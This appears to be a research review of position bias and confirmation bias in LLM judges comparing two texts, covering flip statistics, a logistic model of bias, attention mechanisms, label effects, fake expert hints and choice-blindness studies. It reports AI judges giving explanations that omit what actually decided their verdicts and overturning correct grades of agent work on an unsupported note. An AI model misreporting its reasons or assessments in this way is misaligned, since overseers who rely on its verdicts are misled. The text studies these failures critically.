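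The favoured slot usually changed with the layout. When the summaries came first, GPT-5-mini picked the second slot in both orders on 40.2% of pairs and the first slot on 8.4%. When the article came first, it picked the first slot slightly more often, on 15.4% of pairs against 11.7% for the second. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly preferred the first slot when the article came first, but preferred the second, by 25.5% to 7.2%, when the summaries came first. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, although for GPT-OSS-120b the difference was only one point in one layout. A preference for the first text should therefore not be treated as a fixed trait of a model.

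The pairs of summaries that flipped were barely more similar than the pairs that didn't. Zarei and colleagues measured similarity with text embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, average similarity was 0.876 for pairs that flipped and 0.868 for pairs that didn't. The difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and in three of the eight combinations the flipped pairs were slightly less similar. Comparing who did what to whom in each summary gave much the same result.

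This finding is weaker evidence than it seems that closeness doesn't matter. All the pairs were summaries of the same article at the same length, so nearly all were very similar, and the study couldn't show what happens when similarity is low. Embeddings also measure shared content rather than quality, so two summaries can have almost the same embedding even if one is much worse because it gets a key number wrong. The researchers collected no human labels, so they couldn't check whether the flipped pairs were closer in quality.

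Adding an "Equal" option to the same prompt reduced flips in seven of the eight combinations, but total order disagreement rose in six. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's flips fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but on another 26.4% it answered "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other, which brought total disagreement to 39.2%. In the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its flips rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The change in the prompt's wording alone seems to have strengthened its bias toward the first slot.

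Ties were somewhat more closely related to similarity than flips were. For the three judges that used the "Equal" option, pairs judged "Equal" in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs with a winner in both orders. These judges apparently detected to some extent when two summaries were similar, but they often did not answer "Equal" in both orders.

Verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped rarely contradicted one another. The researchers looked at sets of three summaries of one article for which a judge had picked a consistent winner in all three pairings. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, in which the judge preferred summary A to B, B to C and C to A. However, many sets lacked a consistent winner in at least one pairing. When the summaries came first, GPT-5-mini picked consistent winners in all three pairings for only 127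 of 800 sets.

### Does a larger quality gap make judges consistent?

The usual view is that position matters less as one text becomes clearly better than the other. *Judging the Judges* has the broadest evidence for this, with 15 judges and two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with those from one fixed baseline, Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, the baseline was human work. Judges picked the same winner in both orders on 57 to 82% of MT-Bench pairs, where each judge's figure is an average over all models and tasks. Consistency was lowest for models about as strong as the baseline and rose as the quality gap widened in either direction. The version published in December 2025 concludes that the quality gap strongly affects position bias, while the length of the texts has little effect.

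The way the researchers measured the gap weakens that conclusion, because they computed it from the same verdicts as the consistency. Let w be the share of questions on which a model beats the baseline in both orders, and l the share on which it loses in both. All other pairs, including the flips, count as half a win. The model's overall win rate is then

w + (1 − w − l)/2 = 1/2 + (w − l)/2

and the quality gap is the distance of this rate from 1/2, which is |w − l|/2. Consistency is at least w + l, and w + l can never be smaller than |w − l|. It follows that consistency is always at least twice the gap. A gap of 0.4 guarantees consistency of at least 80%, whatever the judge is like.

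Part of the upward trend is therefore arithmetic. Arithmetic doesn't explain the low consistency near a gap of zero, since two evenly matched models could each win half of the questions, with the same winners in both orders, and the judge would be fully consistent. But inconsistency could also cause the small gap, because a judge that always picks the first slot gives every model a gap of zero, however good or bad its answers are. The gap also describes a model's results over a set of questions. Two models with equal win rates may write very different answers, one much better on some questions and much worse on others, so *Judging the Judges* doesn't measure what happens when two particular texts are nearly the same.

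Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied the difficulty of the choice. They used 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In the easy condition, five models also saw a passage containing the correct answer. In the harder condition, they saw the same two answers without the passage. In a third condition, both answers were irrelevant to the question, so neither was correct.

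They also used two sets of English texts with human preferences. One had 14,346 pairs of long answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering system. The other had 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the original poster and the other, on a similar topic, had not.

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the designated answer when it came first than when it came second. A positive number means the model favoured the first position, and a negative number means it favoured the second.

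| Model | With passage | Without passage | Two irrelevant answers | WebGPT answers | Reddit arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 | +46.5 | −34.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 | +17.3 | −52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 | +30.1 | −48.7 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 | −4.7 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 | +28.3 | −64.2 |

For every model, the order effect grew when the passage was removed, and grew again when neither answer made sense. Labruna and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but three conditions are too few to establish that. Some of Llama's figures reflect formatting problems. Without the passage, Llama gave invalid replies to 2,026 questions when the correct answer came second and to 507 when it came first.

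The comparison between the first two columns is the most informative because both use the same pair of answers, and removing the passage only makes it harder to tell which one is right. The two irrelevant answers produced some of the largest order effects, even though they needn't resemble each other. Similar wording may therefore matter mainly because it often goes with a quality gap that the judge can't detect. That would fit the summary study, in which textual similarity barely predicted the flips.

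These tests mostly involved answering questions and choosing arguments, with small or older models, so the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to judges of lightly edited texts. The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. In the Reddit results, all five models strongly favored the second argument, including three that had strongly favored the first of two WebGPT answers.

### Where order made little difference

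Some close pairs produce no order effect. Usami and colleagues built 96 programming items, each with two correct programs written in different ways, and checked by computer that both gave the same output on every input in a stated range. Three newer judges, Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, called every pair a tie in both orders, under two different prompts. When one program was faulty, gpt-oss-120b picked the correct one every time and Qwen3.8 did so in about 96% of calls, so these two judges were not calling every pair a tie regardless of content.

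Several things could explain the large contrast with the 60 reworded answers. The judges of the programs were instructed to consider only whether the code worked and to ignore style, length and efficiency. Whether a simple program works has a definite answer that a capable model can find, whereas "which answer is better?" leaves room for small preferences. The judges were also different, and the programs came from just eight simple templates. Different wording needn't lead to false preferences, but the result doesn't show which of these conditions matters most.

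Order effects are also modest when judges can usually tell which text is better. On the 102 benchmark pairs with answers of similar length, Qwen3.8 under the neutral prompt chose the better answer 96 times in one order and 89 times in the other. On MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs when Zheng and colleagues gave it two answers from the same model, and for 82% of pairs in *Judging the Judges*, where the answers came from different models of varying strength. The prompts also differed, so the type of pair may not explain the whole difference.

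A judge can also be consistent because it is biased toward something other than position. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citation-like formatting in about 86% of comparisons between answers with the same content, and swapping the order changed that rate by only 2.7 points. Checking consistency by swapping the order would make this judge look reliable, although the correct verdict on every pair was a tie.

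## Why does position decide the verdict when the difference is small?

The usual explanation is that judges favor the text in one position, whichever text it is. This bias doesn't change the verdict when one text is clearly better, but it can outweigh the difference in quality when the texts are almost equally good. A simple model shows how much this explains and where the explanation fails. The cause of the bias is less clear. Researchers have proposed causes related to how language models process text and to their preference for labels such as "A", but they have tested only some of these on judges.

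### A model with two terms

Suppose a judge has to pick a winner. Let d be how much better the judge finds the first text than the second (negative if it finds the second better), and let b be the push from position. Then:

log-odds that the first text wins = d + b

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so even odds give 0 and odds of 3 to 1 give about 1.1. A positive b favours the first slot. Swapping the texts reverses the sign of d but leaves b unchanged.

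A deterministic judge picks the first text whenever d + b is above zero, where d is how much better the first text is than the second and b is the judge's bias toward the first slot. Suppose text A is better than text B by 1, and b is 2. With A first, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, so the judge picks A. With B first, the sum is −1 + 2 = 1, so it picks B. This change of verdict is an order flip. If A were better by 3, the sums would be 5 and −1, and A would win both times. The judge flips whenever |d| is smaller than |b|, and it picks the same slot every time it does.

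Many judges are partly random. In that case the first text wins with probability s(d + b), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. From here on, let d be A's advantage over B. The judge picks the first slot with probability s(b + d) when A comes first and s(b − d) when B comes first. If the two calls are independent, the probability of an order flip is:

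s(b + d) · s(b − d) + [1 − s(b + d)] · [1 − s(b − d)]

The first product is the chance of picking the first slot twice, and the second product is the chance of picking the second slot twice.

| A's advantage (d) | Flips, b = 0 | Flips, b = 0.6 | Flips, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 54% | 79% |
| 1 | 39% | 43% | 71% |
| 2 | 21% | 24% | 50% |
| 3 | 9% | 11% | 27% |

With b = 0.6, the judge picks the first of two equally good texts 65% of the time. This is a substantial bias, but it raises the flip rate only a few percentage points above that of a judge with no position bias. The threshold from the deterministic case, |d| = |b|, is now the point where the flip probability equals 50%. The probability is higher when |d| is smaller than |b| and lower when |d| is larger.

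In this model, d is the gap the judge perceives, which may differ from the real gap. When Labruna and colleagues removed the passage that contained the answer, d shrank towards zero, so the order effect would have grown even if b had stayed the same.

A judge that sees little difference between two texts can avoid flipping if it is allowed to declare a tie. Zarei and colleagues also had judges compare summaries on four separate criteria, with ties allowed. When GPT-5-mini wrote notes on each summary first, it flipped on 20.3% of pairs for informativeness, 0.2% for coherence and none for fluency. Judges mostly declared ties on coherence and fluency in both orders. They picked a winner more often on informativeness, which required working out which summary kept the more important facts. Position seems to matter most when a judge picks a winner without being able to tell the texts apart. GPT-4o-mini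 was an exception, flipping on 13.4% of pairs for fluency when the article came first.

### Separating a steady pull from noise

The direction of the flips helps to separate position bias from random choice. Dividing the two products in the flip formula cancels d and gives e^(2b) as the ratio of first-slot flips to second-slot flips. This ratio is about 3.3 to 1 when b = 0.6 and 1 to 1 when b = 0. A wider quality gap makes flips rarer, but in this model it doesn't change the ratio.

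Published flip rates and first-shown rates are often enough to estimate the split. The calculation that gave 36% and 7% for the average judge in LechMazur's benchmark also works for individual judges:

| Judge | Flip rate | First-shown rate | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 66.3% | 82.3% | about 65% | about 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 51.7% | 56.7% | about 33% | about 19% |

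The split is again approximate, because the first-shown rate also includes verdicts from pairs with a winner in only one order.

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's flips favor the first slot, which is what a strong, consistent position bias would produce. Qwen3.5-122B's pattern looks more like random choice with a slight bias toward one slot. But a judge that consistently favored the first slot on some stories and the second on others could produce the same figures. An experimenter has to repeat identical calls to distinguish these two explanations.

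Zarei and colleagues did repeat identical calls, and their results for GPT-4o-mini don't fit a single fixed b. When the summaries came before the article, identical calls rarely disagreed. If b were fixed, all the flips should then have gone to one slot. But the judge picked the second slot in both orders on 35.75% of pairs and the first slot in both orders on 10.17%, which is too many to explain by so little noise. The push must have differed between pairs in direction as well as size, so a single figure for the position bias of a judge like this is an average across pairs.

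Position bias also depends on the wording of the prompt. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped more often when the prompt offered a tie, although it almost never chose one. Its flip rate was 69.8%, whereas Zarei and colleagues calculated that random changes to its verdicts would have produced a rate of 52.0%. With the summaries first, random changes would have raised the rate from 32.7% to 40.7%, but it fell to 30.8%. Random changes alone therefore don't explain the effect of the new wording.

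Estimating b for a particular pair requires repeated calls in each order. Suppose A wins 45 of 50 calls when it comes first and 20 of 50 when it comes second. The log-odds that A wins are then about 2.2 and −0.4. These estimate d + b and d − b, so half their sum gives d ≈ 0.9 and half their difference gives b ≈ 1.3. The judge slightly prefers A, but the effect of position is larger, so the majority verdict changes with the order.

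*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for ties to the same model and proves that swapping the order separates the difference in quality from the position bias. A single order reveals only their sum, so a good text in an unfavoured slot can look the same as a mediocre text in a favoured one. The method was tested on 1,000 simulated comparisons with one unbiased judge and one biased towards the first slot. It recovered a bias near zero for the unbiased judge and a clearly positive one for the other, but the estimates stayed wrong when it used only one order. The simulated judges followed the model by design, so the test checks the method but doesn't show that real judges behave this way. *BayesJudge* also assumes that each judge's position bias is fixed, which GPT-4o-mini's results above contradict.

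### Fifty trials on the same question

Yagubyan measured instability by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judge the same pairs of answers 50 times. The pairs came from 29 questions in ten categories, with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o for each question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the majority, but the rate varied widely between questions. It averaged 2.9% for about half of them and 23.6% for the rest. Verdicts on coding, writing and reasoning questions tended to be less stable than those on questions about factual knowledge. A single verdict matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took a majority vote of 11 trials.

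These figures mix random noise with position bias, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers across trials. A judge with no randomness that always picked the first slot would pick each answer about 25 times in 50 trials, so its results would look like coin tosses. The 13.6% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the noise within a single order.

That assumes Yagubyan counted verdicts by answer, which is unclear. Yagubyan uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer, which can't be the same if the order was random. This matters for the finding that GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was "A" on 21 of 29 questions. Yagubyan presents this as a bias towards the first position, but acknowledges that the model may have preferred answers from its own family. The results for individual questions make a preference for particular answers more likely. Both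 judges picked "B" in all 50 trials on one reasoning question, and "A" in all 50 on each of two knowledge questions. It would be odd for both judges to always choose the second position on one question and always choose the first on another.

A further test set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in a model's output. Disagreement with the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. If Yagubyan again randomised the order and counted verdicts by answer, a question decided by position alone would show about 38% disagreement over its ten trials. GPT-4o-mini's 2.8% average means that only about two of the 29 questions could have been decided that way. Most of its instability on these questions would then be sampling noise, whereas most of its flips on the summaries came from position. The same judge can apparently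 have either problem, depending on the texts and the prompt.

These judges picked clear winners between two sets of answers that had nearly equal average scores, 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan concludes from this that pairwise comparison exaggerates differences that may not exist, but the judges may have detected differences that the scores were too coarse to show. Averages that high left little room for a better answer to score higher, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If a judge picks the same answer in all 50 randomly ordered trials, position can't be the reason, although a preference for a certain style could be.

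### Attention and distance

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, the *attention* mechanism determines how much information each token's representation takes from other tokens. Most current models use *causal* attention, in which a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. When a judge reads A and then B, the tokens of B can use information from A, but not the reverse. The model therefore processes the two texts differently even if their wording is the same.

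*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that causal attention favours early tokens, and more so in deeper networks. For example, if three tokens spread their attention evenly over themselves and the tokens before them, the third token's representation after one layer comes one third from each token. But the second token's representation now contains part of the first, so the first token's share of the third token's representation grows to 61% after two layers and 79% after three. If nothing counteracts this, the share approaches 100% as the network gets deeper.

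Position encoding, which represents the order of tokens, usually works against this because common methods weaken attention between tokens that are far apart. For a simple version in which attention decays exponentially with distance at rate m, Wu and colleagues estimated that a token in a model with t layers draws most on text about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, this is about 95 tokens back for 10 layers and 380 for 40 layers. The balance shifts towards the beginning of the text with more layers and towards the end with faster decay.

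Their experiments supported this, but on a much simpler task than judging. Small networks made mostly of attention layers saw eight labelled items and had to find the label of the one that matched a query. Even when the matching item's position was random in training, deeper networks did better when it came early. Networks with position encoding learned to favour both ends when they were trained on data in which the match was always first or last, so a model can also learn a position bias from its training data.

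In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that causal attention and position encoding are the only parts of a standard model whose calculations depend on order. They tested judges on RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark used in the tests on exact copies, and measured how often each judge picked the better answer when that answer came first and when it came second.

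| Judge | All questions: first / second | Reasoning: first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% / 66.3% | 80.3% / 66.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.0% / 76.5% | 87.8% / 80.3% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 36.3% / 66.2% | 43.3% / 57.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 29.5% / 76.6% | 42.8% / 62.3% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 61.4% / 59.6% | 62.1% / 54.3% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 74.2% / 74.8% | 78.3% / 73.6% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 79.6% / 69.5% | 83.0% / 68.7% |
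| Qwen1.5-110B | 87.2% / 75.7% | 90.0% / 73.0% |

The smallest Qwen models leaned heavily towards the second answer and the largest towards the first. That fits the theory, since larger models usually have more layers, but they also differ from smaller ones in many other ways. The two Llama models don't show the same trend, because on reasoning questions the smaller one leaned more towards the first answer than the larger one did.

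Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that causal attention favours distant text while the position encoding in these models favours nearby text. Their evidence comes mainly from a task in which a model finds an answer among 20 documents. They also tested judges by blocking attention between the two answers while keeping the position encoding. If they are right, this should move a judge towards the second answer, which is nearer to the verdict. Llama-3-8B did move that way on reasoning questions. Before the blocking, its accuracy was 14 points higher when the better answer came first, and afterwards it was 23 points higher when the better answer came second. But Qwen1.5-7B moved the other way, and its accuracy advantage when the better answer came first grew from 8 to 17 points. Neither model was built to run with attention blocked, so both results could be side effects, but they don't support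 a single explanation for all judges.

They also changed the attention and the position encoding so that the model's output could no longer depend on the order of the answers. This confirms that order can affect the output only through these two components. It doesn't explain why a particular judge prefers the first slot, because making the output independent of order would remove the preference whatever its cause. How a model uses information about order depends on its training.

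Causal attention isn't necessary for position bias either. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studied reward models, which score answers directly instead of writing a verdict. It reports that DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, while the other models favoured the first. DeBERTa's tokens can draw on text in both directions, so its bias must have another source. Removing information about position from the models' internal representations reduced the bias in many cases, which is fairly direct evidence that the models used that information. Such evidence is rare for prompted judges, because almost all research on judge bias compares inputs with outputs and never examines what happens inside the model (*Inside the Unfair Judge*, 2026).

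### A preference for the label

An apparent preference for the first slot may be a preference for its label, such as "A". Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the two preferences in 20 models answering multiple-choice questions. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%.

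The researchers measured bias by how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 on a broad knowledge test, the standard deviation of accuracy across letters was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that "B" might label the first option, barely changed this (5.1 points), but removing the letters cut it to 1.0. Most of this model's bias therefore came from the letters, not the order. Other models, such as llama-30B and falcon-40B, still had a clear position bias without letters. For two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of the three tests, perhaps because their letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

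*Your LLM Judge may be biased*, a post about classifying film reviews, shows that a preference for a label can look like a preference for a position. When asked whether a review was "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive", Llama-2-7B mostly answered B, and it still did after the researchers swapped the two meanings. B was the last option both times, so the model could have been favoring either the letter or the position. When the researchers listed "(B)" above "(A)", the model preferred B even though it was now the first option, which showed that it was following the letter. With the letters P and N instead, its accuracy on negative reviews rose from 15% to 96%, while its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 100% to 75%.

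Neither study had a model compare two texts for quality. Labels probably affect some judges and not others, since renaming the assistants in the MT-Bench test affected Claude-v1 much more than GPT-4. The size of the effect may also depend on how researchers read the answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues took most of their results from the probabilities of the letters. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that when models trained to follow instructions write out their answers, they are more robust than such measurements suggest.

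The multiple-choice study offers some direct support for the two-term model. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues corrected for each LLM's preference among the letters, the LLM had had little confidence in most of the answers that changed. The new answer had usually been among its top two before the correction. A fixed bias toward certain letters should have this effect.

### Why the direction varies

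If these explanations are right, a judge's position bias is the sum of several biases, some towards the first slot and some towards the second. When they nearly cancel out, a small change can reverse the overall direction. For example, Zarei and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, in the layout with the summaries first, gave 37.2% of its verdicts to the first slot. When the prompt offered a tie, the model chose it only 0.5% of the time, but gave 59.5% of its non-tie verdicts to the first slot.

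Training data alone doesn't determine the direction of the bias either. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent pattern among models of different sizes that had learned from the same data, as one might expect if models preferred whichever letter was most often correct in the tests they had read. They suspect a complicated interaction between the data, its order, the size of the model and the training settings.

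The judges' tendency to favour the summary next to the article is harder to explain. A general preference for early text would favour the first summary in both layouts, and a preference for text near the verdict would favour the second in both. The distance between the article and each summary may matter, because a judge has to check the summaries against the article and attention is stronger between neighbouring texts. Nobody has tested this by looking at the judges' attention.

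## Do LLM judges look for reasons to support a first impression?

LLM judges often follow a hint in the prompt, and their explanations often leave out what changed their verdict. There is less evidence that they look for reasons to support their own first impression. That evidence comes mainly from small models answering multiple-choice questions. No published study appears to have tracked a judge's early preference through its reasoning about two nearly identical texts.

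### Three meanings of "confirmation bias"

People use "confirmation bias" for three different behaviours, and each needs its own experiment. A judge may defer to a hint, such as a note saying that an expert has already found a fault. It may favour one text before it starts reasoning, then weigh the evidence to fit that preference. Or it may choose a text for one reason and then give a different one.

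| Behaviour | What the experimenter does | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to a hint | Has the judge assess the same material with and without the hint | The verdict moves towards the hint |
| Reasoning towards an early lean | Records the judge's preference before it reasons, then changes that preference without changing the texts | The judge weighs the same details differently, and this reasoning affects the verdict |
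| Giving reasons afterwards | Changes something irrelevant, such as a label or the order | The verdict changes, but the reasons never mention the cause |

Only reasoning towards an early lean matches the case-building step in the three-step explanation. A hint can lead to confirmation bias if it changes how the judge looks for or weighs evidence, but not if the judge adopts the hint without weighing any evidence. A judge can also give wrong reasons for a choice afterwards without those reasons having affected the choice.

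### False hints to judges that can check the facts

*Grounded but Not Immune* tested judges that could gather their own evidence by inspecting files, querying databases and running code. They had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as reorganising files or fixing software. Four judges assessed five sets of tasks whose outcomes were known. Each judge assessed each item three times without a hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. Each judge then assessed the item three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

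The note overturned 31% of the correct verdicts, averaged over judges and task sets. The rate ranged from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on software fixes to 77% for Qwen3-235B on database tasks, although the 77% is based on only 47 items, of which 36 were overturned. A much weaker note, whose writer admitted only skimming the work, overturned 11%. Some of these reversals could be ordinary variation between runs, since each verdict is the majority of three runs and can change even without a note.

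In one example, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there both with and without the note. It passed the work without the note, with 0.99 confidence in that verdict, but failed it with the note, with 0.70 confidence in that verdict. When it failed the work, the judge wrote that the database evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert. It had read the evidence correctly, so it deferred without weighing the evidence in a biased way.

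Another example comes closer to confirmation bias. An agent's research answer had to link to a film's cast page on Wikipedia. It named the page and added a footnote number, but had no clickable link. Without the note, the judge decided that the footnote implied the link, and it passed the answer. With the note, it decided that the answer merely described the page, and it failed the answer. Each verdict was the same in all three runs.

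A hint can also change which evidence a judge looks for. In a task about a database of about 300,000 employees, the agent had invented a table of 12 people and analysed that instead. Without a hint, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. When told in a note that the work was complete, the judge made 11 calls, never counted the real employees and rated the work 95% complete. Participants in Wason's number task made a similar mistake when they ran only tests that fitted their guess.

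The researchers had a panel of three models sort the harmful reversals by cause. For the two Claude judges, the panel attributed 67% and 75% of these reversals to "over-trust", in which the judge investigates much as before, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it. This category includes both the database example and the footnote example, so we can't tell from these percentages how often the note changed how the judge weighed the evidence and how often the judge just deferred to it.

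Some deference is reasonable. The judges weren't told that a note was false, and an expert's opinion is normally evidence. The notes also corrected some wrong verdicts. With them, Sonnet 4.6 gained 81 correct verdicts and lost 78, while Opus 4.7 gained 150 and lost 287. Still, a note that gives no details should carry little weight with a judge that has just counted all 200 records.

These results show that a suggested verdict can change how a judge reads the same evidence. They don't show that displaying a text first has the same effect, because a text's position in the prompt isn't a claim about it. When the researchers varied the wording of the note, asserting a fault affected the judge about three times as much as only asking the judge to check for it.

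*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested a subtler hint. Six judges scored an improved answer on its own, and again with the history of its refinement. With the history, four judges scored it higher, and ChatGPT and GPT-4o scored it lower, by between about 1% and 6%. These mixed results don't support the paper's claim that refined answers consistently score higher. The paper also says that the judges never gave the refinement as a reason for their scores. But the history included the original answer, so the scores may have changed because the judges had a worse text for comparison.

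### Reasoning towards an early lean

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured what models preferred before they reasoned. They gave multiple-choice questions to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the probability a model gave to each option without any reasoning, and treated these probabilities as its initial belief. They measured the strength of the belief by its entropy:

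H = −(1/log n) Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

Here n is the number of options and Pᵢ is the probability of option i. H is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely, so a low value means a strong belief. With two options, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an H of about 0.08, while 0.64 and 0.36 give about 0.94.

The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on questions of everyday knowledge. When the model was confident in its initial answer, it wrote shorter reasoning that supported that answer more often. The reasoning also included more about the answer it supported and less about why the alternatives were wrong. The final answer also depended less on how relevant and explicit the reasoning was.

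Wan and colleagues also had models answer using reasoning written by another model. They picked questions where this reasoning pointed to a different answer from the answering model's first choice, and measured how often that model followed the reasoning.

| Model answering | Author of the reasoning | Questions | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | Everyday knowledge | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
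| Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Everyday knowledge | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | Social situations | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Social situations | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

Wan and colleagues see strong evidence of confirmation bias in their results, but an unbiased reasoner would do many of the same things. An easy question needs only a short explanation, and a model that is confident because it knows the answer should keep that answer when given a bad argument against it. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had changed a model's belief without changing the question. If a judge has a position bias, swapping the order of the two texts does this by changing which text it favors at first.

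It is also unclear whether the findings carry over to close pairs. A judge that gives two similar texts probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36 has a weak belief by this measure, and weak beliefs had the least influence in the study. A judge with a strong position bias could have a strong belief even about a close pair, but then position alone would decide most of its verdicts, and biased reasoning would have little further effect.

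Models seem to treat their own earlier choices differently from those of other models. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran et al., 2025) found that a model tended to stick with its first answer when it could see that answer. The tendency disappeared when the model was told that the answer came from another model. It then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. This is evidence that a model sticks to its own choice when that choice is written in the prompt. A judge's first impression isn't written anywhere, so it might not have the same effect.

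### Explanations that leave out the cause

In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah tested whether judges mention what changes their verdicts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers labelled each text with an author or a date, then swapped the labels without moving the texts.

When the labels dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. When the dates were swapped, that fell to 42%. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as coming from an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. Gemini's largest shift, 22 points, came from labelling one story as written by a human and the other as written by an LLM. Several other shifts were only 3 to 6 points, which is too small to mean much with 100 pairs.

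None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label; they cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. When a label changed a verdict, the explanation therefore left out the cause. Many verdicts had no such omission, because a 30-point shift is compatible with the labels having made no difference to 70% of the pairs.

The prompt required the judge to give the number of the better response first and the reason second. A language model writes its output in order, so the written reason couldn't have influenced the verdict. For the question-answering pairs, the prompt also instructed the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which encourages reasons of that kind. *The Silent Judge* is good evidence that explanations can omit a cause of the verdict, but it could not have detected a judge reasoning to support an early preference.

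Judges do mention some irrelevant influences in their explanations. When GPT-5.5 and two other commercial judges in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* chose the version with citation-like formatting, their explanations nearly always mentioned sources or citations. Ye and colleagues likewise describe judges that favoured answers with fake citations and said so. Perhaps judges mention a citation because it looks like a good reason to prefer an answer, and omit a date because it doesn't look like one. If so, they would rarely mention position, even when it had decided the verdict.

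### The stocking experiment

People can also leave position out of the reasons they give for a choice. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in a shop where 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which pair was the best quality, and explained why. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

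The researchers found the effect by accident, while trying without success to influence people's choices through smell. They weren't sure what caused it, but suggested that shoppers may habitually hold off on the first items they see in favour of later ones.

Critics have disputed what the experiment shows about self-knowledge since at least 1978, when the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published a reply. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that many interpretations confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might truthfully report comparing the feel of the stockings and choosing the pair that seemed softest, even if its position made it seem softer. The article also objects that these interpretations treat people's reasoning about a past choice, or their memory of it, as direct observation of the choice being made.

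Another problem is that asking which pair is the best quality implies that one of them is, so anyone who accepts this will look for a difference between the stockings. The experiment therefore shows that position can affect a choice without appearing in the reasons people give for it, but not that people first felt drawn to the pair on the right and then searched for evidence in its favour.

### Defending a choice that the judge did not make

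An experimenter can test the link between reasons and choices more directly by misreporting a choice to whoever made it. Psychologists call the failure to notice this "choice blindness". Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. They noticed 9% of the 200 switches. In the other cases, they justified the response they had rejected, although some of their reasons still fitted the one they had chosen.

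Wu then told 15 LLM judges that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The judges could still see their original answer, so most of them could catch the error just by rereading it. Removing the reasoning from that answer, leaving only a letter, significantly raised acceptance in four of the 15 models. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models still almost always caught the error.

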